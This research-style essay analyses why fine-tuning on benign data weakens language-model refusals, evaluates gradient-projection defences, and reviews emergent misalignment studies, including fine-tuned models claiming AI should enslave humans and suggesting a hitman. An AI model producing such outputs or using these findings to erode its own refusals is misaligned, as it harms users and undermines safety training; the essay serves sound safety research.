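Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as arithmetic problems, can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. This is surprising if refusals depend on only a few sharp directions, because training on arithmetic would have to move the weights along those directions to weaken refusals. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues argue that training can start along directions that are flat for safety and still reach the sharp ones, because its path curves.

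A random step would almost certainly move the weights very little in the directions that affect refusals. Suppose refusals depend on d sharp directions in a model with n weights, and call the space they span the safety-sensitive subspace. If the step has length 1, the part of it inside that subspace has a squared length of d/n on average. With d = 100 and n = 3 billion, the step moves the weights by only about 0.0002 there. Even if the curvature were 100 in each sharp direction, the safety loss would rise by less than 0.000002.

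Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which fewer than 100 training steps on ordinary instructions sharply weakened refusals. Either the gradient points into the sensitive subspace from the start, or the training path enters it later. They call the first case trivial and focus on the second.

### Three conditions and a fourth-power law

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights and H the Hessian of the same loss. Training moves the weights along −g, but g itself changes on the way, at a rate that H determines. After a time t, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the weights have moved by

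−tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

The first term is a straight line and the second bends it. Now let F be the Fisher matrix for the safety data, and let P project onto the safety-sensitive subspace. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: d eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient barely enters the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
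3. Curvature coupling: the bend does enter it, so ‖F^(1/2)PHg‖ is at least some positive number γ.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − cxy and the safety cost ½λy², and start at x = y = 0. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so training sets off along x, which is perfectly flat for safety. But the slope along y is −cx, which grows as x does. Since x is about t, y moves at a speed of about ct and reaches ½ct². The safety cost is then

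½λ(½ct²)² = λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. With c = 0.1 and λ = 100, the damage is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2. A developer who tested refusals a tenth of the way through training would see one ten-thousandth of the final damage, which could make the failure look sudden.

In this example γ is c√λ, so the loss increases by γ²t⁴/8. Springer and colleagues state their law as λγ²t⁴, but they derive γ²t⁴ in their proof. The stated version counts λ twice, since γ² already includes it.

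The law also requires the initial gradient to be very close to orthogonal to y. If the fine-tuning loss has an extra term −0.01y, the weights start moving along y at once, and until t = 0.2 this term moves them further than the bend does. Over that period, the drop in safety grows roughly as t².

### A gap in the proof

Springer and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their conclusion that, under the three conditions, the fourth-power rise is inevitable early in training. It shows only that the safety loss is at least the quadratic term minus a remainder of order t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the remainder can exceed the whole predicted rise.

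A small change to the example shows that the gap matters. The fine-tuning loss, and therefore the training path, stays the same, but the safety cost becomes ½λ(y − ½cx²)². Its Hessian at the starting point is still zero along x and λ along y, so all three conditions hold. On the training path, y is almost exactly ½cx², so the two terms nearly cancel and the cost grows only as λc⁶t⁸/128. At t = 2 it is 0.0002 instead of 2.0.

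The damage disappears because the sensitive direction rotates. It points along y at first and tilts as x grows, so the path stays at right angles to it. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow for rotation and require the coupling to be stronger than the rotation's effect. This condition rules out the example, but it also means that coupling alone doesn't guarantee damage.

### Seven datasets and the overlap score

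To test the first condition, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe replies from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe chatbot answers. They compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection and built a Fisher matrix for every weight matrix. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. This is partly automatic, since 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. The steep decline among those 100 is evidence for the condition, but without a comparison on ordinary text it doesn't show that safety is unusual.

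They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. "Alpaca, selected" consists of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers picked for having gradients similar to those of harmful examples.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
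|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum, dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

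Two of the LoRA runs on Llama had a harmfulness score of 1.10, compared with 1.11 before training. Springer and colleagues nevertheless write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness and that this confirms the damage is unavoidable. Training on arithmetic problems made Qwen almost as harmful as training on bad advice did, but it hardly affected Llama. The Qwen runs used twice the learning rate, so the difference may come from larger steps as well as from the models' geometry.

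The two flat results are consistent with the theory, because a fourth-power rise would be too small to detect at first. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA for longer. The model answered 6.2% of harmful requests before training, 2.4% after training on 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000. However, any gradual drift could produce that pattern, so it isn't specific evidence of a fourth-power rise.

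Springer and colleagues define an overlap score to connect the damage to geometry. They flatten and compress the weight change from a finished run into a vector δ, and the score is δᵀFδ, which is twice the quadratic estimate of the damage to safety. With full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets scored about as high as the openly harmful data, and the benign datasets scored much lower.

The selected Alpaca examples were an exception. After full fine-tuning, they made both models about as harmful as bad advice did, yet their score didn't clearly separate them from the benign data. A geometric warning would be most useful for examples like these, because their harm is harder to recognise by reading than that of dangerous financial advice. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca instructions may explain the poor separation.

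For LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness, even though LoRA produced the two most harmful Llama models. Springer and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights or that its restricted updates make the bending more important.

Even where the score works, it doesn't show how the weights reached their final position. A straight path into the sensitive subspace would score just as high as a curved one. The score also depends on the length of the update, so doubling every weight change quadruples the score without changing the update's direction. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to predict which tasks will do damage, but developers can't use it before training because calculating it requires the finished weights.

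None of the experiments measures the coupling γ or how the damage grows with time. Springer and colleagues consider the second-order calculation too expensive, but the third condition requires only the vector Hg and not the whole Hessian. Two gradients are enough to estimate it, one at the original weights and one after a tiny step h along −g:

Hg ≈ [g(θ₀) − g(θ₀ − hg)]/h.

Saving the model at frequent intervals would show whether the safety loss grows as t⁴ or as the t² expected from a direct slope. Growth as t⁴ wouldn't prove that the path bends, though. If an output depends on w², a straight path along w also gives a squared error that grows as t⁴.

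### Whether training starts at right angles to safety

The selected Alpaca data fit poorly with the second condition. Researchers chose these examples by comparing gradients before fine-tuning, and the examples did more damage than random ones in three of the four settings, with a particularly large gap for full fine-tuning of Llama. This suggests that a direct slope matters.

Guo and colleagues ran the opposite test, using two published ranking methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. They then fully fine-tuned the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions with extra refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

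| Model before fine-tuning | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra refusals | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra refusals | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict usually helped, by as much as 29 points, but it never came close to preserving refusals. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for damage to occur.

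Bending could explain the remaining damage, but so could a small direct slope, since even the least conflicting examples in a dataset may conflict somewhat. Training on 100 random examples also lowered the original model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, a general disruption that is hard to explain by movement in a subspace that matters only for safety.

*NeuronGuard* (2026), a method for making safety training more robust, provides another hint of first-order conflict. In a large fraction of its fine-tuning steps, the gradients for the user's task and for safety had a negative inner product, so a small gradient step on the task would make safety worse. But two random vectors also have a negative inner product half the time, so the size of the conflict matters more than its sign.

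### Projecting every gradient

Springer and colleagues argue that projecting updates away from the sensitive subspace protects the model only temporarily, because curvature bends the training path back into it. This is true of a method that checks the gradient once and then trains normally, but not of one that projects every update away from the same fixed subspace, as CrispEdit is designed to do with its sharp directions. If no update has a component in that subspace, their sum has none either, however strongly the fine-tuning loss curves.

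A fixed projector can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate. In the second version of the two-weight example, holding y at zero causes damage that ordinary training avoids. The table gives the safety cost at t = 2, again with c = 0.1 and λ = 100.

| Safety cost | Ordinary training | Fixed projector, y = 0 | Projector updated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½λy² | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½λ(y − ½cx²)² | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 0 |

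The fourth-power law for ordinary training is therefore irrelevant to a defence that projects every update, which depends instead on how far the sensitive subspace rotates during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues say that a projector would have to follow the changing subspace, but they don't measure the rotation, and their appendix treats it only as a correction to the drift of unprojected training.

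*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) lists five defences that restrict gradients or updates in similar ways. One is GuardSpace, from *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which Springer and colleagues cite as an example of the null-space approach. GuardSpace runs harmful prompts through the model, records the inputs to each layer and builds a projector onto the null space of their covariance. It applies this projector to the LoRA weight change itself throughout training, so the optimiser can't move the change out of that null space.

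Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in. A classifier judged 2.4% of the model's replies to unseen malicious prompts unsafe before training, 3.6% after training with the projector, and 52.0% after training without it. Accuracy on arithmetic was almost the same with the projector (28.0%) as without it (28.6%). Over eight epochs, or passes through the training data, the rate of harmful answers stayed close to its minimum with the projector but rose above 20% after six or seven epochs without it.

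This is good evidence that a fixed projector can keep working throughout an ordinary fine-tuning run. It doesn't show that a projector built from the Fisher matrix would do the same, because a change in the exact null space of a layer's inputs is safe for those inputs at any step length, however much the Fisher subspace rotates. GuardSpace also depends on how much reference data it has. The unsafe share was 24.8% with 120 harmful prompts and fell to 4–6% only with more than 220.

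These directions do rotate during fine-tuning, at least in activations. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and repeatedly re-estimated the directions that control refusal. These moved steadily away from the original ones as the model became more harmful. With a penalty on movement within the original directions, attacks succeeded about as rarely as on the unmodified models. Using the original directions throughout was evidently adequate there, perhaps because the penalty itself limited the rotation.

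### A small subspace or a separate one

The first part of the instability condition requires only that the safety-sensitive subspace be small. A defence that blocks the directions in this subspace can avoid harming other abilities only if those abilities don't depend on the same directions. For example, refusals could depend on a few directions that arithmetic also depends on.

Fair evidence suggests that the sensitive subspace for refusals is small. Guo and colleagues compared Fisher matrices from 100 refusals with those from 100 answers to science questions, using the original chat model without extra refusal training. The largest Fisher eigenvalue for each weight matrix accounted for an average of 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science answers. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that the gradient from a single refusal points in almost the same direction as the average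 gradient over a batch of safety examples.

But refusals tend to use the same words, unlike answers to science questions, and similar target text could by itself make the gradients similar. Training the model to give one stock reply to harmless questions would be a useful comparison, because the replies would have uniform wording without the safety content.

The size of the safety curvature is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues found that extra refusal training lowered the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, which seems at odds with the claim that alignment sits in sharp directions. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised the largest eigenvalue in the last layer's down projection, the final matrix of its feed-forward block, by a factor of 11.2, compared with only 1.2 for science questions. They argue that this renewed sharpness makes refusals fragile.

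The rise in curvature could equally be a symptom of lost refusals. Guo and colleagues compute the Fisher matrix from the refusals in their dataset, not from replies sampled from the model. If a model refuses with probability p, their method gives a curvature of (1 − p)² with respect to the log-odds of refusing, while the true Fisher curvature is p(1 − p). As p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the first falls a hundredfold and the second about ninefold. Both rise again when fine-tuning makes the model less certain to refuse.

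A very confident model can therefore look flat at the point of measurement and still lose its refusals. At p = 0.99, the quadratic formula predicts a divergence of 0.10 for a change in the log-odds that lowers p to 0.5, but the actual divergence is 0.64.

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) infer that fine-tuning leaves safety mechanisms largely intact and only shifts them to less influential regions. They compared the loss surfaces of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning and found a structural difference of 1.46% for harmful content, against 20.37% for general data.

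Their measurement covers very little of the surface. For each model, they chose two directions from gradients on harmful and benign inputs, moved the weights over a 20-by-20 grid and computed the loss on 32 examples at each point. The structural difference is one minus the absolute correlation between the curvatures on the two grids. If fine-tuning made the surface 11 times as sharp everywhere, the correlation would still be 1 and the difference 0%. The measurement could also miss a rotation of the two directions, because they are chosen separately for each model.

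The loss may also be the wrong measure of refusal. The harmful data consist of instructions, so Bach and colleagues appear to have measured how well the model predicts the wording of harmful requests. A model could predict that wording equally well before and after it stopped refusing the requests. The 1.46% figure therefore doesn't contradict Springer and colleagues, but it isn't strong evidence for a stable safety subspace.

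Other results do support the idea that fine-tuning leaves much of the safety training in place. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. Starting the reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with about 10,000 extra refusals.

Researchers disagree about whether the safety-sensitive subspace is separate. *LSSF*, a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning, relies on the observation that a low-rank safety subspace stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general abilities. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no such isolation in five Llama and Qwen models. An earlier version of their paper, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, made a broader claim.

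Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and treated the dominant directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful replies. Keeping only the part of an update inside the candidate subspace preserved more of the update's effect, whether on mathematical skill or on harmfulness, than keeping an equally large part in random directions. When they mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the candidate subspace from the resulting update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together.

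They also compared the dominant directions of the updates. The updates from training on harmful replies overlapped more with those from training on mathematics than with the alignment update. If safety had its own subspace, one would expect alignment and harmful training to share it, since one makes refusals more likely and the other makes them less likely.

These findings count against the second part of the instability condition more than the first. If mathematics and safety depend on the same influential directions, training on mathematics probably doesn't start at right angles to the directions that affect safety, and the damage can be explained without any bending. However, Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by the size of the weight change, while Springer and colleagues chose them by curvature. Repeating the experiments with the leading eigenvectors of the safety Fisher matrix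 would test the condition directly.

Ponkshe and colleagues also conclude that subspace-based defences face fundamental limits, which is hard to reconcile with GuardSpace's small loss in arithmetic performance. The timing of the projection may explain the difference. Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions from a finished update that already depended on them, whereas GuardSpace restricts the update from the start of training, so the model can learn the task in another way.

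## Fine-tuning data that fit many solutions

GuardSpace can block weight changes in some directions and still teach a model arithmetic because many different changes fit the same training examples. The edit loss is equally low for all of them, and it is flat along the directions that connect them. But they can have very different effects on other inputs. Which of these changes training reaches depends on the optimiser, the starting weights and the scale of the weights, as well as on the examples.

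### One example and two weights

Suppose a model has the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights at zero, and one training example with input (1, 1) and target output 1. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit this example exactly. The loss, ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², has a curvature of 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so a step of any length along (1, −1) leaves the loss unchanged.

The gradient always points along (1, 1), so gradient descent moves both weights equally and stops at (½, ½). This change, of length 0.71, is the smallest that fits the example, but it also moves the output for the input (0, 1) from 0 to ½. The weights (1, 0) fit the example just as well and leave that output at 0, but require a change of length 1. *Direction Matters* (2020) gives the general rule that, in linear regression, gradient descent never moves the weights at right angles to the data, so it finds the solution closest to its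 starting point.

ROME would give a different solution because its formula accounts for other inputs through the covariance of their keys, a term that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. If the keys in the reference text had covariance diag(1, 99), the formula would give (0.99, 0.01), which would barely change the output for (0, 1).

Which solution is closest depends on how the weights are scaled. Suppose training adjusts v₁ and v₂, where w₁ = 3v₁ and w₂ = v₂. The model can compute the same functions as before and starts from the same one. But the gradient for v₁ is three times as large as the gradient for v₂, and each change in v₁ changes w₁ by three times as much. So w₁ moves nine times as fast as w₂, and training ends at (0.9, 0.1). *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula, which multiplies the gradient for w by JJᵀ,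 where J holds the derivatives of w with respect to v. Here JJᵀ is diag(9, 1).

Adam gives yet another answer, because it moves v₁ and v₂ by equal amounts.

| Weights that training adjusts | Optimiser | Solution (w₁, w₂) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | gradient descent | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| v₁ and v₂, with w₁ = 3v₁ | gradient descent | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| v₁ and v₂, with w₁ = 3v₁ | Adam | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 |
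| v₁ and v₂, with w₂ = 3v₂ | gradient descent | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this kind of selection implicit regularisation and notes that whether it helps depends on the data and the architecture.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while GPT-4o gave none before fine-tuning. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this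 effect emergent misalignment.

The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. On the 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. So the code alone can't be the cause, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent behind the answers.

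The effect is uneven across models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Bad advice works better than insecure code on small models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and every combination of model and advice gave a misalignment rate between 17% and 35%. Surface features also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once.

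### Why the broad solution is easier to reach

Fine-tuning data consisting of bad medical advice fit at least two solutions. The model could learn to give bad advice only on medical questions, or bad answers to everything. Suppose a weight n acts only on medical questions, and a shared weight b acts on all questions with three times the effect of n. The tendency to give a bad answer is then n + 3b on medical questions and 3b on others. Training should bring n + 3b to 1.

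Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at n = 0.1 and b = 0.3, by the same calculation as before. The tendency on other questions is then 0.9, although the data included none of them. The purely narrow solution, n = 1 and b = 0, fits equally well but is about three times as far from the starting point.

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue for an explanation of this kind in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution needs a smaller weight change than the narrow one and is more stable. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty on drift from the original model's predictions suppressed the general misalignment, but the misalignment returned after a little more training without the penalty.

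The two-weight example can reproduce part of that return. Suppose the penalty holds b at zero and stops n at 0.8. After the penalty is removed, the remaining error raises n and b in the proportion 1 to 3, until n = 0.82 and b = 0.06. The tendency on other questions rises from 0 to 0.18. If the narrow solution had fitted the data perfectly, the gradient would have been zero and the weights would not have changed.

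If different kinds of bad data all act through a shared b, they should produce similar weight changes. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found relatively high cosine similarities between these weight changes, as well as shared low-dimensional subspaces.

### Training for a narrow solution

Kaczér and colleagues tested several ways to keep the misbehaviour narrow. The table shows results from single runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The persona-vector method adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction.

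| Training | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| With a persona vector | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| With 5% random harmless examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| With 5% selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The last row is close to a narrow solution. The model gave as much bad medical advice as before but misbehaved far less elsewhere, and the same happened with legal advice, security advice and insecure code. Kaczér and colleagues selected harmless answers to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than misaligned models do. They also removed refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent.

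In the two-weight example, a harmless answer to a non-medical question adds the requirement 3b = 0, which together with n + 3b = 1 leaves only the narrow solution. The KL penalty works differently because Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the bad advice. It opposes the change that the task requires, and in the example it would shrink n and b by the same factor. In the experiment, general misalignment fell by 92% and medical misalignment by 31%. The judge's cut-off could explain some of this difference. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100, so the same shift in scores can lift most of the milder cases above the cut-off but few of the severe ones.

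A penalty aimed at the unwanted trait works better than a KL penalty. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports experiments in which one model learned from another's outputs. Penalising drift along a trait direction only when it exceeded a tolerated band cut misaligned answers from 29.6% to 6.5% and left task accuracy at 99.9%. A KL penalty strong enough to cut misaligned answers to 9.9% lowered accuracy to 91.1%.

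Changing only the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to help. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Misalignment generally rose as the training loss fell, and none of the 29 schedules they tried gave better behaviour on other questions at a similar or lower loss. The example predicts this, since a schedule changes how fast the weights move along (1, 3) but not where they end.

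By the same reasoning, stopping early shouldn't help either, because the tendency on other questions is always nine tenths of the tendency on medical ones. Betley and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their training curves for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Schreiber and Goldstein disagree. In their seven runs where misalignment appeared, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without statistically significant misalignment. If they are right, the weights don't follow a straight path. But a small effect may not be statistically significant in a test on 720 responses, so some misalignment may already have been present at those checkpoints.

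The solutions that look narrow may also be broader than they seem. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* notes that studies disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents emergent misalignment. It traces much of the disagreement to the standard test questions, because lengthening the prompts substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment.

### Whether the broad solution is flatter

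Greater stability suggests a flatter minimum, but the comparison depends on the size of the disturbance. In the two-weight example, the loss has the same curvature at every solution, so noise of a fixed size raises the loss equally at all of them. If the noise is instead half as long as the weight change, its length is 0.5 for the narrow solution and 0.17 for the purely broad one (n = 0, b = ⅓), and on average it raises the loss nine times as much for the narrow solution. A short weight change can therefore look more stable even where the surface is no flatter. The broad solution seems to be shorter and more stable, but showing that it is flatter would require measuring the edit loss's curvature at both solutions.

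The answer matters for training methods that seek flat minima. The main one is sharpness-aware minimisation, which *Bi-LoRA* (2025) describes as minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. In the example this maximum is 5ρ² at every exact solution, so minimising it doesn't favour the narrow one. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) makes the same point with another linear model, in which flatness doesn't distinguish a minimum that relies on misleading features from one that relies on dependable features.

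In a real network, the curvature can differ between solutions. If the broad solution is flatter, training on bad advice with a method that seeks flat minima would favour that solution and make the side effects worse. One could test this by training on the same advice with and without sharpness-aware minimisation, stopping both runs at the same loss, and comparing the side effects.

A direction can also be flat for the edit loss but sharp for the model's other predictions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) took eight weight directions from the updates of three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. At the original weights, Nadaf measured how quickly a step along these directions changes the model's predictions on 64 reference sequences. The total curvature of the eight directions was 6.9 times that of eight random directions.

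Nadaf concludes that there is no flat direction, but he rules out only directions where the second-order term vanishes, not those with low curvature. He found that the divergence grows as the square of the step, as it also does in random directions. The comparison of curvatures is more useful. It suggests that broad misalignment uses directions that are sharper than average for the model's ordinary predictions. But the comparison has no control with harmless fine-tuning, and any fine-tuning may favour sharp directions because gradients tend to be larger there.

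Blocking those eight directions during training only reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 22.6% to 20.9%, so the optimiser evidently found other weight changes with much the same effect.

### Persona features and pretraining

The two-weight example assumes a shared weight with a large effect but doesn't explain why a language model would have one. One proposal is that models learn persona features during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them. A persona feature is a direction in the activations that encodes a kind of character, such as a villain.

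Experiments on activations support this. When Vetter and colleagues added a single such feature to the activations of Gemma 3 27B, 62% of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In the other three models, randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Nadaf found a persona subspace before any fine-tuning and removed it from the activations throughout training. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left the rate at 27.5%.

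But removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the result wasn't a narrow solution. Nadaf measured both effects with the same alignment score, so they aren't independent results. He also found that the first training step on insecure code already favoured misaligned answers, contrary to what the Alignment Instability Condition requires. But a first step on ordinary chat favoured them slightly more, so this can't be what distinguishes insecure code.

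The effect can't be due only to fine-tuning erasing earlier safety training, because *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports it in a base model, which had received no such training.

The evidence on pretraining is weaker. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activate the persona features, and found that many were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from them did, with a misalignment rate of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. So the content matters, but so does either the question-and-answer format or the other model's phrasing.

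A result from Zhang and colleagues favours the format. They trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. The misalignment from upvoted answers suggests that some of the damage comes from forgetting earlier training. Adding or removing the villain documents during pretraining would show whether they create the persona features, but Vetter and colleagues didn't have the computing budget for it.

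## Steering along directions the model rarely uses

Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma by adding a persona feature to its activations. Steering adds αv to the activations at one layer, where v is a fixed vector and α is the strength. A common way to get v is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one average activation from the other.

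### Steering as a bias edit

Steering every token by the same αv is equivalent to changing a layer's bias b, because

Wk + b + αv = Wk + (b + αv).

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) relies on this and trains v as an ordinary weight. The bias must be added at the same point in the model as the steering vector. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias deeper inside the block receives different gradients. A method that steers only some tokens isn't a fixed weight edit.

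For small α, steering changes the model's predictions by a divergence of about ½α²vᵀMv, where M is the Gauss-Newton matrix for the bias. K-FAC treats a bias as a weight whose input is always 1, so the input factor is the same for any text and only the output factor S distinguishes one steering vector from another. The key covariance C therefore does not help choose a safe v.

Because a bias acts at every token, M reflects the combined effect of all the positions a prediction depends on. If 100 positions each move a token's score by the same amount, steering all of them has 10,000 times the side effect of steering one, by the quadratic formula. The number of steered tokens also mattered in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), where MMLU performance collapsed when the best baseline settings were applied to every token instead of only the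 prompt's last one. The model wrote fragments of web addresses.

### Little variation and little sensitivity

A model's output can be very sensitive to a direction along which its activations hardly vary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a small network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* in which an input x produces the hidden activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃ = x. The last column gives the curvature of a squared loss on the output.

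| Hidden unit | Activation | Output weight | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| h₃ | x | 1 | 1 |

The activation h₁ is called causally disconnected because no change to it reaches the output. The activation h₂ is called dormant because it never varies on the data but would change the output if pushed. The h₂ direction lies in the null space of the activations' covariance, yet a push of 1 along it moves the output by 2. Measuring M would show this effect.

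M does not predict the effect of strong steering if the response is max(0, α − 3), which has zero slope and curvature at α = 0 but reaches 2 at α = 5. Smooth responses can also stay small near α = 0 and grow at larger α. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) derives an upper bound on the divergence for a vector with no first-order effect on the token scores. The bound has no quadratic or cubic term in α, but it still has a term in α⁴.

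### Dormant directions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues studied activation patching, which copies part of the activations from one prompt into a run on another. Patching along a unit vector v adds a multiple of v to the activations, so it is equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the two prompts.

In the small network, let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching along v from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The effect comes from h₂, which the network never normally uses, and h₁ only determines the size of the push. The result therefore wrongly suggests that the network stores its input along v.

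Makelov and colleagues' main example uses sentences in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. GPT-2 Small correctly continues with "Mary". They trained a direction in a middle feed-forward layer to make the model favour "John", and measured how much of the log-odds in favour of "Mary" it removed.

Patching along the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for "Mary". Part of the direction lies in the null space of the layer's output matrix and can't affect the output by itself. Without that part, patching removed only 13.5%. Replacing the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference, so the direction had an effect that the layer's normal activity didn't. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices.

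A direction in the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, passed a similar test. It removed 140.7% of the preference. Without the component that the relevant attention heads ignore, it still removed 127.5%.

The same mechanism may explain some fact edits. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along single activation directions. When they removed the null-space component, the interventions failed almost completely. ROME can therefore install a fact in a layer that never stored it, by activating a dormant path.

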